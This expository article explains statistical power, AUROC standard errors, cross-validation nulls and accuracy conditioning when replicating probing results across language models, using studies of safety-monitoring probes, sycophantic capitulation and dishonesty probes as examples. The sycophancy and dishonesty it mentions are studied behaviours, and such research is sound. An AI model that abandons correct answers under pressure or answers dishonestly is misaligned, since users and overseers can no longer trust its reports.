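# Statistical Power and Accuracy Conditioning in Replicating Probing Results Across Language Models

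## What a probing experiment measures and what counts as replicating it

Probing is a method for testing what information a language model's activations contain. A researcher records the activations while the model processes text, trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, and tests the classifier on examples not used in training. If its predictions are more accurate than chance, the property is decodable from the activations. Researchers have probed for parts of speech, the truth of statements, harmful requests, and signs that a model is about to answer wrongly.

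Safety teams care whether such results carry over from one model to another. Probes are a common monitoring tool because they add almost no computation to running a model. But each new model needs its own probe, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, note that nobody knows in advance how well that probe will perform. When the same experiment gives a lower score on a second model, or one no better than chance, there are several possible causes. The second experiment may have had too few examples, which lowers its statistical power (the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists). The two models may answer the underlying questions correctly at different rates, so that each probe was trained on different material. Or the models may actually differ in what they represent.

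### From hidden states to a probe score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. Kazei recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer, before the model began its answer. Many probing studies use this position because the state there can contain information from the whole prompt and the model computes the first token of its answer from it.

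A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant: w·h + b. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns that sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples, while the language model stays frozen. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses such a probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The mass-mean probe is simpler. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, and scores a new state by how far it extends in the direction of that difference.

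A probe with thousands of weights and a few dozen training examples can fit almost any labelling of those examples. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) encountered this problem in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* when they tried to predict whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would drop a correct answer after the user objected to it. Their pilot had 52 exchanges from 13 questions, and the hidden state had about 30 dimensions for every exchange. The probe scored 0.81 on its own training examples but 0.53 on questions it had not seen, where 0.5 is chance. They held out whole questions rather than single exchanges because exchanges about the same question share most of their text, so a probe could do well just by recognising the question.

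That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive has the higher score in seven of the nine positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

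Plain accuracy is harder to compare between models because it depends on how common each label is. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) sampled 2,560 responses per model to find harmful tool calls, and one model produced only two. A classifier that labelled every response harmless would be about 99.9% accurate on that model despite having learned nothing, and its AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the share of positives or the choice of cut-off, but an estimate from two positives is nearly worthless.

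Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score, even a high AUROC, can't be interpreted without knowing how much simple inputs already predict. In Kazei's data, for example, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were to questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year, so a classifier could predict many refusals from the wording alone. Kazei therefore compared the probe with the best of several text-only classifiers, and the probe was more accurate by 7.4 percentage points.

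An older safeguard is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced to check whether a probe was reading the representation or memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, one assigned to each word, and compared the results with those for real parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about the representation. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, measures the gap between the real and control tasks as a difference in AUROC.

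### Why decodable does not mean used

A good score on held-out examples establishes that the hidden state contains information about the label, but a probe cannot determine whether the model uses that information to produce its output. To test this, researchers alter the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country never appears in the text, so the model has to supply it internally. From layer 12 onwards, a probe could read the country at the last token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. Yet when Merin swapped the hidden state at that token for one from a prompt about another country, the answer did not change to match. The same kind of swap at an earlier position did change the answer. So the probe could read the country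 at a position where the model was not using it.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use when it gets an answer wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of trials in which the model had output a wrong one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found that a probe could distinguish positive from negative film reviews with above-chance accuracy in a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so some of what a probe finds comes directly from the input.

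Replicating a probing result on a second model shows, at most, that the information can be decoded from that model too. Probes on two models could reach the same AUROC even if the models use the information differently.

### Labels from the input and labels from the model

Some probing targets are properties of the input. Whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on the model, so a study uses the same labelled examples for every model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 models this way. They fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences and evaluated it on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. By their criterion, the probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Both probes had the same number of labelled training sentences, so training set size cannot explain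 the gap.

Other targets are properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly, refused, or gave in to pressure. For these, the researcher has to run the model first and use its responses as the labels, so the sample size depends on the model.

The follow-up study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), shows how few questions can remain for a probe after filtering. It put the same 568 trivia questions to eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The model answered, a simulated user objected in one of four styles (plain doubt, a claim of authority, an emotional appeal, or an appeal to what others think), and the model answered again. An exchange could count as giving way only if the first answer was right. To keep the probe from learning which questions were hard, the study used only matched questions, on which the same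 model gave way in some exchanges and held firm in others. For Qwen2.5-7B, a judge model scored the first answer as correct on 345 of the 568 questions. With part of the pool reserved for later intervention tests, 75 matched questions remained for the probe, compared with 17 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A more accurate model can yield less usable data. The 0.5B model had too little largely because it answered few questions correctly. Qwen2.5-14B answered many more correctly, but it gave way least often, in 15.1% of exchanges, and ended up with 61 matched questions against the 7B model's 75. Refusal rates vary even more. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous entities, Kazei found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 1.7%. At those rates, 800 questions yield about 500 refusals from Llama and 14 from Qwen3.

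The name of a target does not always show which sort it is. Aamir and Bin Adil study sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with the user over the truth) as behaviour. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset, a scripted assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the label records whether the claim is false. All 20 of their models read the same conversations, and the labels are the same for every model. A strong result on their task and a weak one on Aamir and Bin Adil's would not contradict each other, even if both came from the same model.

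*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a probing experiment by its task, the model that encodes the text, and the classifier, and notes that a comparison usually changes only one of these to avoid confounds. This is easy with an input target, because the model can be changed while the task and classifier stay the same. With a behaviour target, changing the model also changes the labels and the set of eligible examples, and therefore the task.

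Moving to a new model can therefore change the number of usable examples, the task accuracy (how often the model answers correctly), and the model's architecture and training. When people say that two models differ, they usually mean only their architecture and training, and even these can be hard to separate. Kazei found a much stronger correctness signal in Llama than in Qwen. By testing a larger Qwen model, Kazei could rule out parameter count as the main reason, but could not separate the effect of the model family from the effect of how its developers had trained it.

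The changes also affect the estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, including the set of examples it covers. For Aamir and Bin Adil, it is the AUROC for telling "gave way" from "held firm" on questions that this particular model first answered correctly and then sometimes gave way on and sometimes held firm on. A second model's score covers a different set of questions. Selecting on correctness can therefore shift a score just by changing the questions, whatever the sample size.

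### Four findings behind "did not replicate"

If the original experiment found a clear signal and the repeat did not, "did not replicate" can mean at least four different results, which support different conclusions.

The repeat may be non-significant, meaning that its score is no higher than chance could plausibly produce, but that by itself gives no reason to think the effect is absent. Aamir and Bin Adil tested significance with a permutation null. They shuffled the labels within each question, reran the whole procedure 20 times, and required the real score to exceed the average shuffled score by two standard deviations. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 17 matched questions, scored 0.678 against a threshold of 0.686 and failed. Qwen2.5-3B passed with a lower score, 0.617, because its 66 matched questions gave it a threshold of only 0.572. Llama-3.2-1B failed in the first study, scoring 0.548 against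 a threshold of 0.581 with 40 matched questions, and passed in the second, scoring 0.569 against 0.559 with 84. Its score hardly changed, though sample size was not the only difference, since the second study also used more questions and more varied objections.

A score can also fall below a fixed threshold. Before collecting data for the second study, Aamir and Bin Adil decided that a direction would count as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70. Five of their eight models scored lower, though four of those five had beaten their own permutation null. The same data from Qwen2.5-3B therefore count as a successful replication if the rule is "better than chance" and a failed one if the rule is "at least 0.70". Li and Kim's criterion has elements of both rules, since it required the probe to do significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage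 points. A threshold is a sensible way to judge whether a signal is strong enough for some purpose, but a measured score of 0.69 or 0.71 has sampling error, so the true value may be on the other side of the threshold.

To claim that the second model has a weaker signal than the first, a researcher has to test the difference between them, not just show that one result is significant and the other is not. Aamir and Bin Adil gave no confidence intervals for the AUROCs of Qwen2.5-7B (0.778) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.720), and they accept that the larger model's smaller sample could explain the drop. Their intervention experiment allows a better comparison. They removed the probe's direction from the hidden states throughout the exchange. Because this affected the first answer as well as the second, they compared only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the removal.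 The rate of giving way fell by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3) and rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B (interval −2.0 to 4.8). If the two runs are treated as independent, the difference of 6.2 points has an interval of roughly 1 to 11, which is evidence of a real difference between these two results, though not of its cause.

The strongest negative finding is that an effect is negligible. An equivalence test can show this if the researcher decides beforehand how small an effect must be not to matter, and the whole plausible range then falls within that margin. Aamir and Bin Adil rightly observe that the Llama interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval fits within plus or minus 5 points but not within plus or minus 3, so whether it shows a negligible effect depends on the margin. Their statement that removing the direction in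 Qwen2.5-1.5B "moves nothing" overstates the evidence. The estimate was a fall of 2.1 points and the interval ran from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1, so the result is still compatible with a fall of 4.8 points, the full size of the effect in the 7B model.

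## How test-set size and error counts limit what a probe can show

A probe's AUROC is an estimate from a limited number of test examples, and another sample of questions would give a somewhat different value. If that variation is large, an experiment can easily miss a real signal. The variation depends on how many test examples fall into each class. When the probe predicts the model's errors, the model's task accuracy determines how the examples divide between the classes.

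### The sampling error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Let θ be the true AUROC, n₁ the number of positive test examples and n₂ the number of negative ones. Then

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₂)

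The AUROC is an average over n₁n₂ positive–negative pairs. The term θ(1 − θ) would be enough if the pairs were independent, but each example belongs to many pairs, so one oddly scored example affects every pair that contains it. The other two terms account for this dependence. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, so Q₁ − θ² measures how much two pairs that share a negative vary together. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives, and Q₂ − θ² does the same for pairs that share a positive.

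A researcher can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting from the data or approximate them as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. Using one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients, Hanley and McNeil got a standard error of 0.032 by counting, 0.031 with the approximation, and 0.030 with a more laborious maximum-likelihood fit.

The formula becomes simpler when the probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels. Then θ is 0.5. Of any three examples, each is equally likely to have the lowest score or the highest, so Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3. Substituting these values gives the null variance:

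σ₀² = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)

This is exact for continuous scores on a single held-out test set. Hai and Li (2026) use it in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to work out when a social bias audit of a model is too small to be informative.

In both formulas, the variance depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 10 errors and 190 correct answers, the null standard deviation σ₀ is 0.094. Adding correct answers without limit lowers it only to 0.091, because the variance approaches 1/(12 × 10). Adding ten errors instead lowers it to 0.068. Away from the null, the variance similarly approaches (Q₂ − θ²)/n₁ as the number of correct answers grows. Each of the 10 errors is in a tenth of all the pairs, so a single unusual error can move the AUROC by as much as 0.1.

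### The same signal with fewer errors

Suppose a probe predicts errors in two models with a true AUROC of 0.65 in each. A researcher evaluates it on 200 held-out questions per model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Model A answers 60% of the questions correctly and makes 80 errors, while Model B answers 95% correctly and makes 10.

The test detects a signal when the observed AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 1.645 null standard deviations (σ₀). With σ₀ at 0.042 for model A and 0.094 for model B, the thresholds are 0.569 and 0.654. Across repeated experiments, estimates would vary around the true AUROC of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.040 for A and 0.097 for B. Model A's threshold is about two standard errors below 0.65, so the power is about 98%. Model B's is slightly above 0.65, so the power is about 48%. The experiment on model B would therefore miss the signal about half the time,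 although the probe's true performance is the same in both models.

The table gives the same calculation for intermediate accuracies. Its last column is the minimum detectable effect, the lowest true AUROC that the test would detect with 80% power. All these figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when there are only 10 errors.

| Task accuracy | Errors / correct answers | σ₀ | AUROC needed for significance | Power if the true AUROC is 0.65 | Lowest AUROC detectable with 80% power |
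|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 / 120 | 0.042 | 0.569 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 40 / 160 | 0.051 | 0.584 | 90% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 20 / 180 | 0.068 | 0.612 | 71% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 10 / 190 | 0.094 | 0.654 | 48% | 0.73 |

The minimum detectable effect is roughly 2.5σ₀ above chance, which is the sum of 1.645 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for 80% power. For model B, this is an AUROC of 0.73. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.70, the level that Aamir and Bin Adil required of a usable direction, would fail the test on model B about a third of the time.

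Adding questions solves the problem, but it takes many more of them. At 95% accuracy, detecting an AUROC of 0.65 with 80% power takes about 500 questions, of which the model would get 25 wrong. Matching the null standard deviation that model A has with 200 questions takes about 1,000.

A model that is nearly always wrong causes the same difficulty, because correct answers are the rare class. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, looked for a direction in small models' final hidden states that would indicate whether an answer was correct. A probe scored 0.683 in cross-validation but 0.516 on fresh prompts. Sadasivan repeated the experiment on a second model, which gave only 9 correct answers to 193 prompts. The probe scored 0.519, which Sadasivan counted as another failure to find a real direction. But with those counts σ₀ is 0.099, and an approximate 95% interval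 runs from 0.33 to 0.71, which includes both the original 0.683 and the 0.63 that Sadasivan had set as a passing score. The fall on fresh prompts is a reason to doubt the original result, but the second model's score adds very little to that doubt.

At least one failure also becomes more likely as a study covers more models. If the signal is present in ten models and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the chance that all ten detect it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A researcher should expect about two tests to fail by chance, so it would be a mistake to look for a feature of those two models that explains the failures.

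### Testing the difference between two models

A probe result that is significant in model A but not in model B does not by itself show that the models differ. Andrew Gelman gave a simple example in *the difference* (2005). One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first is significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two experiments are compatible with the same underlying effect.

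The mistake also occurs when p-values are well away from the 5% line. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compared a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. These p-values correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

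For models A and B, the standard error of the difference in AUROC is √(0.040² + 0.097²), or about 0.10. Suppose the probe scores 0.65 on model A and 0.60 on model B. The score for A is 3.6 null standard deviations above chance and the score for B is 1.1, so only the result for A is significant, but the difference of 0.05 between the scores is half its standard error. Even if the probe scored 0.50 on model B, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is still not significant at the 5% level.

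This direct test needs a lot of data. If model B had no signal and the true difference were therefore 0.15, a one-sided test would detect that difference only about 43% of the time. With 10 errors, the experiment can neither show that B has the signal nor reliably show that B has less of it than A.

Hanley and McNeil calculated how many examples it takes to compare two AUROCs from separate samples. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.80 with 80% power in a one-sided test requires 158 positives and 158 negatives in each sample. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.75 requires 652 of each class per sample. Their formula gives about 200 of each class for 0.55 against 0.65, a range in which many probe results fall. A study large enough to detect a signal in each model can therefore be much too small to show that one signal is weaker than the other.

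### Shared questions and clustered examples

Researchers usually give both models the same questions, and this can reduce the number they need. If some questions are easy for both probes and others hard for both, the two AUROCs tend to be too high or too low together, and part of the error cancels in the difference. With a correlation r between the two estimates, the variance of the difference is

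SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂

Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), developed this correction for two tests applied to the same patients. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) provided a version that does not assume any particular distribution of scores.

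Pairing helps more when the two standard errors are similar. If both are 0.04 and the correlation r is 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.057 to 0.040, as much as doubling the number of questions would. For models A and B, the same correlation lowers it only from 0.105 to 0.084, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from model B's 10 errors.

The standard paired methods also assume that each case has one true label and two scores, like a patient who either has the disease or does not. That assumption fails when the probes predict errors, because model A may wrongly answer a question that model B answers correctly.

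When two models are tested on the same questions, a bootstrap over questions can estimate the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs. The researcher draws questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set, keeping both models' scores and labels for each question drawn. The researcher then recomputes the two AUROCs and their difference, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error, including the effect of any correlation from the shared questions. It does not include the variation that would come from training the probes on different examples.

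Drawing whole questions also avoids treating related examples as independent. A study may include four paraphrases of each question, several sampled answers per question, or the hidden states of many tokens from one answer. For a simple average, correlation between examples from the same question multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 questions, four paraphrases of each, and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 200 examples provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. AUROC behaves similarly when paraphrases of a question tend to have the same label and similar scores.

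This problem is common in evaluations of language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for measuring how much researchers understate the standard error when they count repeated samples as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If an error bar is half its proper size, an estimate one true standard error from chance appears to be two standard errors away. Ignoring clustering can therefore produce a spurious original finding or a spurious difference between models.

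When one class is very small, a bootstrap resample may contain no examples of it, which leaves the AUROC undefined. With two errors in a large test set, this happens in about 13% of resamples. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports its intervals as unavailable in such cases, and some of the intervals it does report are very wide. For a probe on the model Mistral, tested on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.57 with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79, a range that includes both a useless probe and a good one.

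### Cross-validation and the choice of layer

The formulas above apply when a researcher trains a probe on one set of examples and tests it once on another. When data is scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every example has a score from a probe that did not train on it. But they also use each example's label to train the probes that score the other four parts, so the scores and labels are not fully independent, even if the hidden states contain no signal.

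Hai and Li measured the effect by running their entire procedure on random noise. The AUROC still averaged about 0.5, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀. As a result, a test that used σ₀ and was meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 7 to 11%. They therefore use 1.4σ₀, chosen to exceed the inflation they measured, which reduced the false-positive rate to 2 to 4%.

They also found a more serious error in an earlier version of their analysis. They had repeated the cross-validation with five random seeds and divided σ₀ by √5, as if the five scores came from independent experiments. But each seed only splits the same examples differently. On noise, this test produced false positives 22 to 37% of the time.

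A wider null distribution reduces power. If models A and B had to pass a test based on 1.4σ₀, and the estimates varied around 0.65 as much as before, power would fall from 98% to about 91% for model A and from 48% to about 25% for model B. The factor of 1.4 is specific to Hai and Li's procedure. Another study can find its own factor by running its procedure on noise or shuffled labels.

Choosing the best layer raises the average of the null distribution as well as changing its spread. A model with 30 layers gives the researcher 30 chances to get a high score by luck, although these chances are not independent because neighbouring layers are similar. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether four models would answer medical questions correctly, with each question written in four styles, and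 then repeated the training with shuffled labels. Over all layers, the shuffled AUROC averaged 0.488. At the best layer, it averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style, and reached 0.62 in one case. The scores with real labels were 0.71 to 0.77, so the study's finding is not in doubt, but a best-layer score of 0.60 on a new model would be much less convincing.

A permutation null can account for both problems if each shuffle repeats the whole procedure, including the cross-validation and the choice of layer, and if there are enough shuffles. Aamir and Bin Adil's threshold depends on a standard deviation estimated from only 20 shuffles, and that estimate has an error of about 16%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this error alone makes the threshold uncertain by about 0.03. The model missed the threshold by 0.008, so another 20 shuffles could easily have changed its result from a failure to a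 success.

### Why first estimates run high

So far, we have treated the true AUROC as known. But a researcher planning a replication usually takes the expected effect from the original paper, and published effects tend to be too large. Vasishth, Mertzen and colleagues (2018) explain why in *The statistical significance filter leads to overoptimistic expectations of replicability*. Journals and authors favour significant results. When power is low, an estimate has to be well above the true effect to be significant, so most significant results are overestimates.

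They demonstrated the problem with seven direct replications, involving 268 participants, of a study of how people read German sentences. The original experiments had 28 participants each, and their estimates were so noisy that even non-significant replications were fully compatible with them. Larger experiments generally gave more precise estimates and smaller effects.

The same thing happens to model B. Its true AUROC is 0.65 and the score needed for significance is 0.654, so every significant result is an overestimate. The average significant score would be about 0.73. For model A, which has far more errors to test on, the average would be 0.652, so selecting only significant results would barely inflate it.

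Suppose a researcher reads a published score of 0.73 from an experiment like the one on model B and wants to repeat it on another model with 95% accuracy. Based on that score, 200 questions should give about 80% power. But if the true AUROC is 0.65 in the new model too, the power is 48%, so even after a power analysis the researcher has about an even chance of reporting a failed replication. It is safer to plan for the smallest signal that would matter. At 95% accuracy, 80% power to detect an AUROC of 0.60 requires about 1,100 questions, including 55 errors.

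Experiments on language models show the same shrinkage. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, identified directions in the hidden states of three models that distinguished more empathetic from less empathetic text, and tested whether altering the hidden states along those directions changed how empathetic the models' replies were. A language-model judge scored the replies from 1 to 7. Sampling error affects these behavioural effects in the same way as it affects probe AUROCs. In Llama-3.1-8B, one effect fell from +1.38 points with 8 prompts to +0.62 with 50, and became uncertain because the 95% interval for the larger sample, from −0.04 to +1.26, included zero. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction lowered the score by 0.53 points with 15 prompts and by 0.40 with 50, and the interval for the larger sample, from −0.51 to −0.30, excluded zero.

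Sampling error is enough to explain the fall in the Llama estimate from 1.38 in the 8-prompt pilot to 0.62 with 50 prompts. The interval at 50 prompts implies a standard error of about 0.33. With the same spread and only 8 prompts, the standard error would have been about 0.83, which is larger than the whole drop.

Jisun reports the estimate from the largest sample in each case and states what the smaller samples could have detected. The tests that removed directions from Llama and Qwen used 15 prompts, enough to detect only effects of about one point or more. Jisun therefore concludes that those models showed no large effect, but leaves open whether there was a smaller one, such as the 0.40-point effect in Gemma.

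## What selecting on the model's own accuracy does to a comparison

Accuracy conditioning means using a model's right and wrong answers to select, label, match or adjust the examples. As a result, each model's probe is often tested on a different kind of question. This can create a gap between two models whose internal signals are equally strong, or hide a gap between models whose signals differ. Adding more examples reduces sampling error but cannot correct this problem.

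### Forms of accuracy conditioning

Accuracy conditioning takes six common forms, and each has its own estimand.

| What the researcher does | What the probe score then describes | Problem for a comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only correct answers | How well the probe detects some other property, such as dishonesty, on questions this model gets right | The models get different questions right, and some correct answers are guesses |
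| Keeps only errors | How well the probe separates kinds of error, such as those the model would admit and those it would defend | One model's errors may be near misses and the other's blind guesses |
| Uses correctness as the label | How well the probe separates this model's correct answers from its errors | Both classes contain different questions in each model |
| Keeps questions that both models answer correctly | Performance on questions within reach of both models | Most of these questions are easy |
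| Discards answers at random until both models have the same accuracy | The same quantity as before, with different class sizes | The questions within each class still differ |
| Adjusts for accuracy in a regression | The gap expected between the models if they were equally accurate | The adjustment can remove part of a real difference |

Researchers usually have a good reason to condition on accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil required a correct first answer because a model cannot abandon a correct answer it never gave. Studies of dishonesty face a similar problem. If a model gives the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower because it does not know the right one, it is mistaken rather than dishonest, and a probe trained on such answers might learn to detect ignorance instead.

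Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used two filters to avoid this. For honesty, they used MASK, a benchmark that asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes and then pressures it to answer falsely. They trained probes on the hidden states from the dishonest answers, but only for questions the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. For spam detection, they asked the model whether each email was spam and compared its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) for "Yes" and "No". They kept an email in the evaluation set if the correct answer had the higher logit.

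Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this spam filter also admits emails the model is very uncertain about. An email that the model cannot classify has about an even chance of passing. If a model recognised 40% of the emails and guessed on the rest, 70% would pass, and 43% of those would be guesses. They suggest requiring a minimum difference between the two logits. That would remove many of the guesses, but the same minimum may be stricter for one model than for another if their logits have different ranges.

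### Lucky guesses

Guesses matter most when correctness is the label. Suppose a model answers some four-option questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. If its accuracy is 40%, it answers 20% of the questions reliably and guesses on the other 80%. A quarter of those guesses are right, which adds another 20%, so half of its correct answers are guesses.

Suppose that a probe can tell known answers from guesses with an AUROC of 0.80, and that a guess looks the same inside the model whether or not it turns out to be right. The researcher can see only which answers are correct, not which are guesses. In half of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the model knew the correct answer, and the probe ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time. The other half compare two guesses, so the probe ranks them correctly 50% of the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.65.

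At 90% accuracy, only 3.7% of the correct answers are guesses and the measured AUROC is about 0.79. The probe detects knowledge equally well in both models, but its measured AUROC is 0.14 lower in the less accurate model.

The general relation is

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (π − π′)(true AUROC − 0.5)

where π is the share of known answers among those labelled correct and π′ is their share among those labelled wrong. In the first model, π is 0.5 and π′ is 0. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) studies two sets contaminated in this way, and the relation follows from an equation in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019).

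Both papers also cover how contamination affects training. With unlimited data, the scoring rule with the highest AUROC on the contaminated labels also has the highest AUROC on clean ones, so guesses would lower the measured score without making the probe worse. The probe itself can get worse when data is limited. The bound on its extra error is proportional to 1/(π − π′), so it is twice as large for the model with 40% accuracy as it would be with clean labels.

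A researcher who knows the guessing rate can reverse the formula and recover 0.80 from 0.65. But models often have partial knowledge. If a model with 70% accuracy guesses among all four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, 14% of its correct answers are guesses. If it can always rule out two options, the share is 43%. A true AUROC of 0.80 would come out as 0.76 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, and the researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone which case applies.

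Grading errors also make some labels wrong, which can raise or lower a score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether four models' confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, predicted correctness. The original grading program often rejected correct answers that came inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models were wordier. After Cacioli corrected the program, measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

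With the corrected labels, the AUROC for Mistral-7B, the model whose accuracy rose most, fell from 0.855 to 0.792. Random grading errors would have made the original score too low, so the answers that the program wrongly rejected must have had lower log-probabilities than Mistral's other correct answers. With the original labels, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence appeared (rank correlation −1.00). With the corrected labels, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other.

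### Correct answers to different questions

Even with perfect grading and no guesses, two models can answer different questions correctly. Suppose a researcher tests a dishonesty probe on 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. In both a weak model and a strong one, the probe's AUROC is 0.90 on the easy questions and 0.60 on the hard ones. For each model, the researcher keeps only the questions it answers correctly when asked neutrally, and averages the AUROC over them.

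| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 400 of 500 (80%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 50 of 500 (10%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Share of correct answers that are to easy questions | 89% | 58% |
| Average AUROC over correct answers | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Average AUROC with easy and hard weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The probe appears to work better in the weak model only because that model's correct answers are mostly to easy questions. Collecting 100,000 questions would leave the gap at 0.10 and make it highly statistically significant.

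The gap disappears when the researcher weights each model's results to the same mix of questions, here half easy and half hard. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. In this example, any shared mix gives the two models equal scores; with 80% easy questions, both would score 0.84. If one model's probe were better on easy questions and the other's on hard ones, the mix could decide which model came out ahead, so the researcher should choose the mix before seeing the scores.

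Weighting reduces precision because it relies heavily on the rarer questions. The weak model's 50 hard questions have to count for as much as its 400 easy ones, so its 450 correct answers give about as much precision as 178 equally weighted ones. The strong model loses almost no precision, since its 825 correct answers are equivalent to about 806 equally weighted ones. If the weak model had answered no hard questions correctly, weighting could not have made the comparison possible.

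The measure of difficulty also has to come from outside the two models, for example from a third model's accuracy or from how well known a question's subject is. Even then, some difference in difficulty will usually remain. The 50 hard questions that the weak model got right are probably among the easier ones, so they may not be comparable to the strong model's 350. Finer categories of difficulty reduce this problem but leave fewer questions in each.

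Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly also removes the gap. If their successes are independent within each category, the models share 380 easy questions and 35 hard ones, and both score about 0.87. But this comparison can hide real differences. If the strong model's AUROC on hard questions were 0.75 instead of 0.60, the gap on the shared questions would be 0.013, compared with 0.075 if easy and hard questions were weighted equally.

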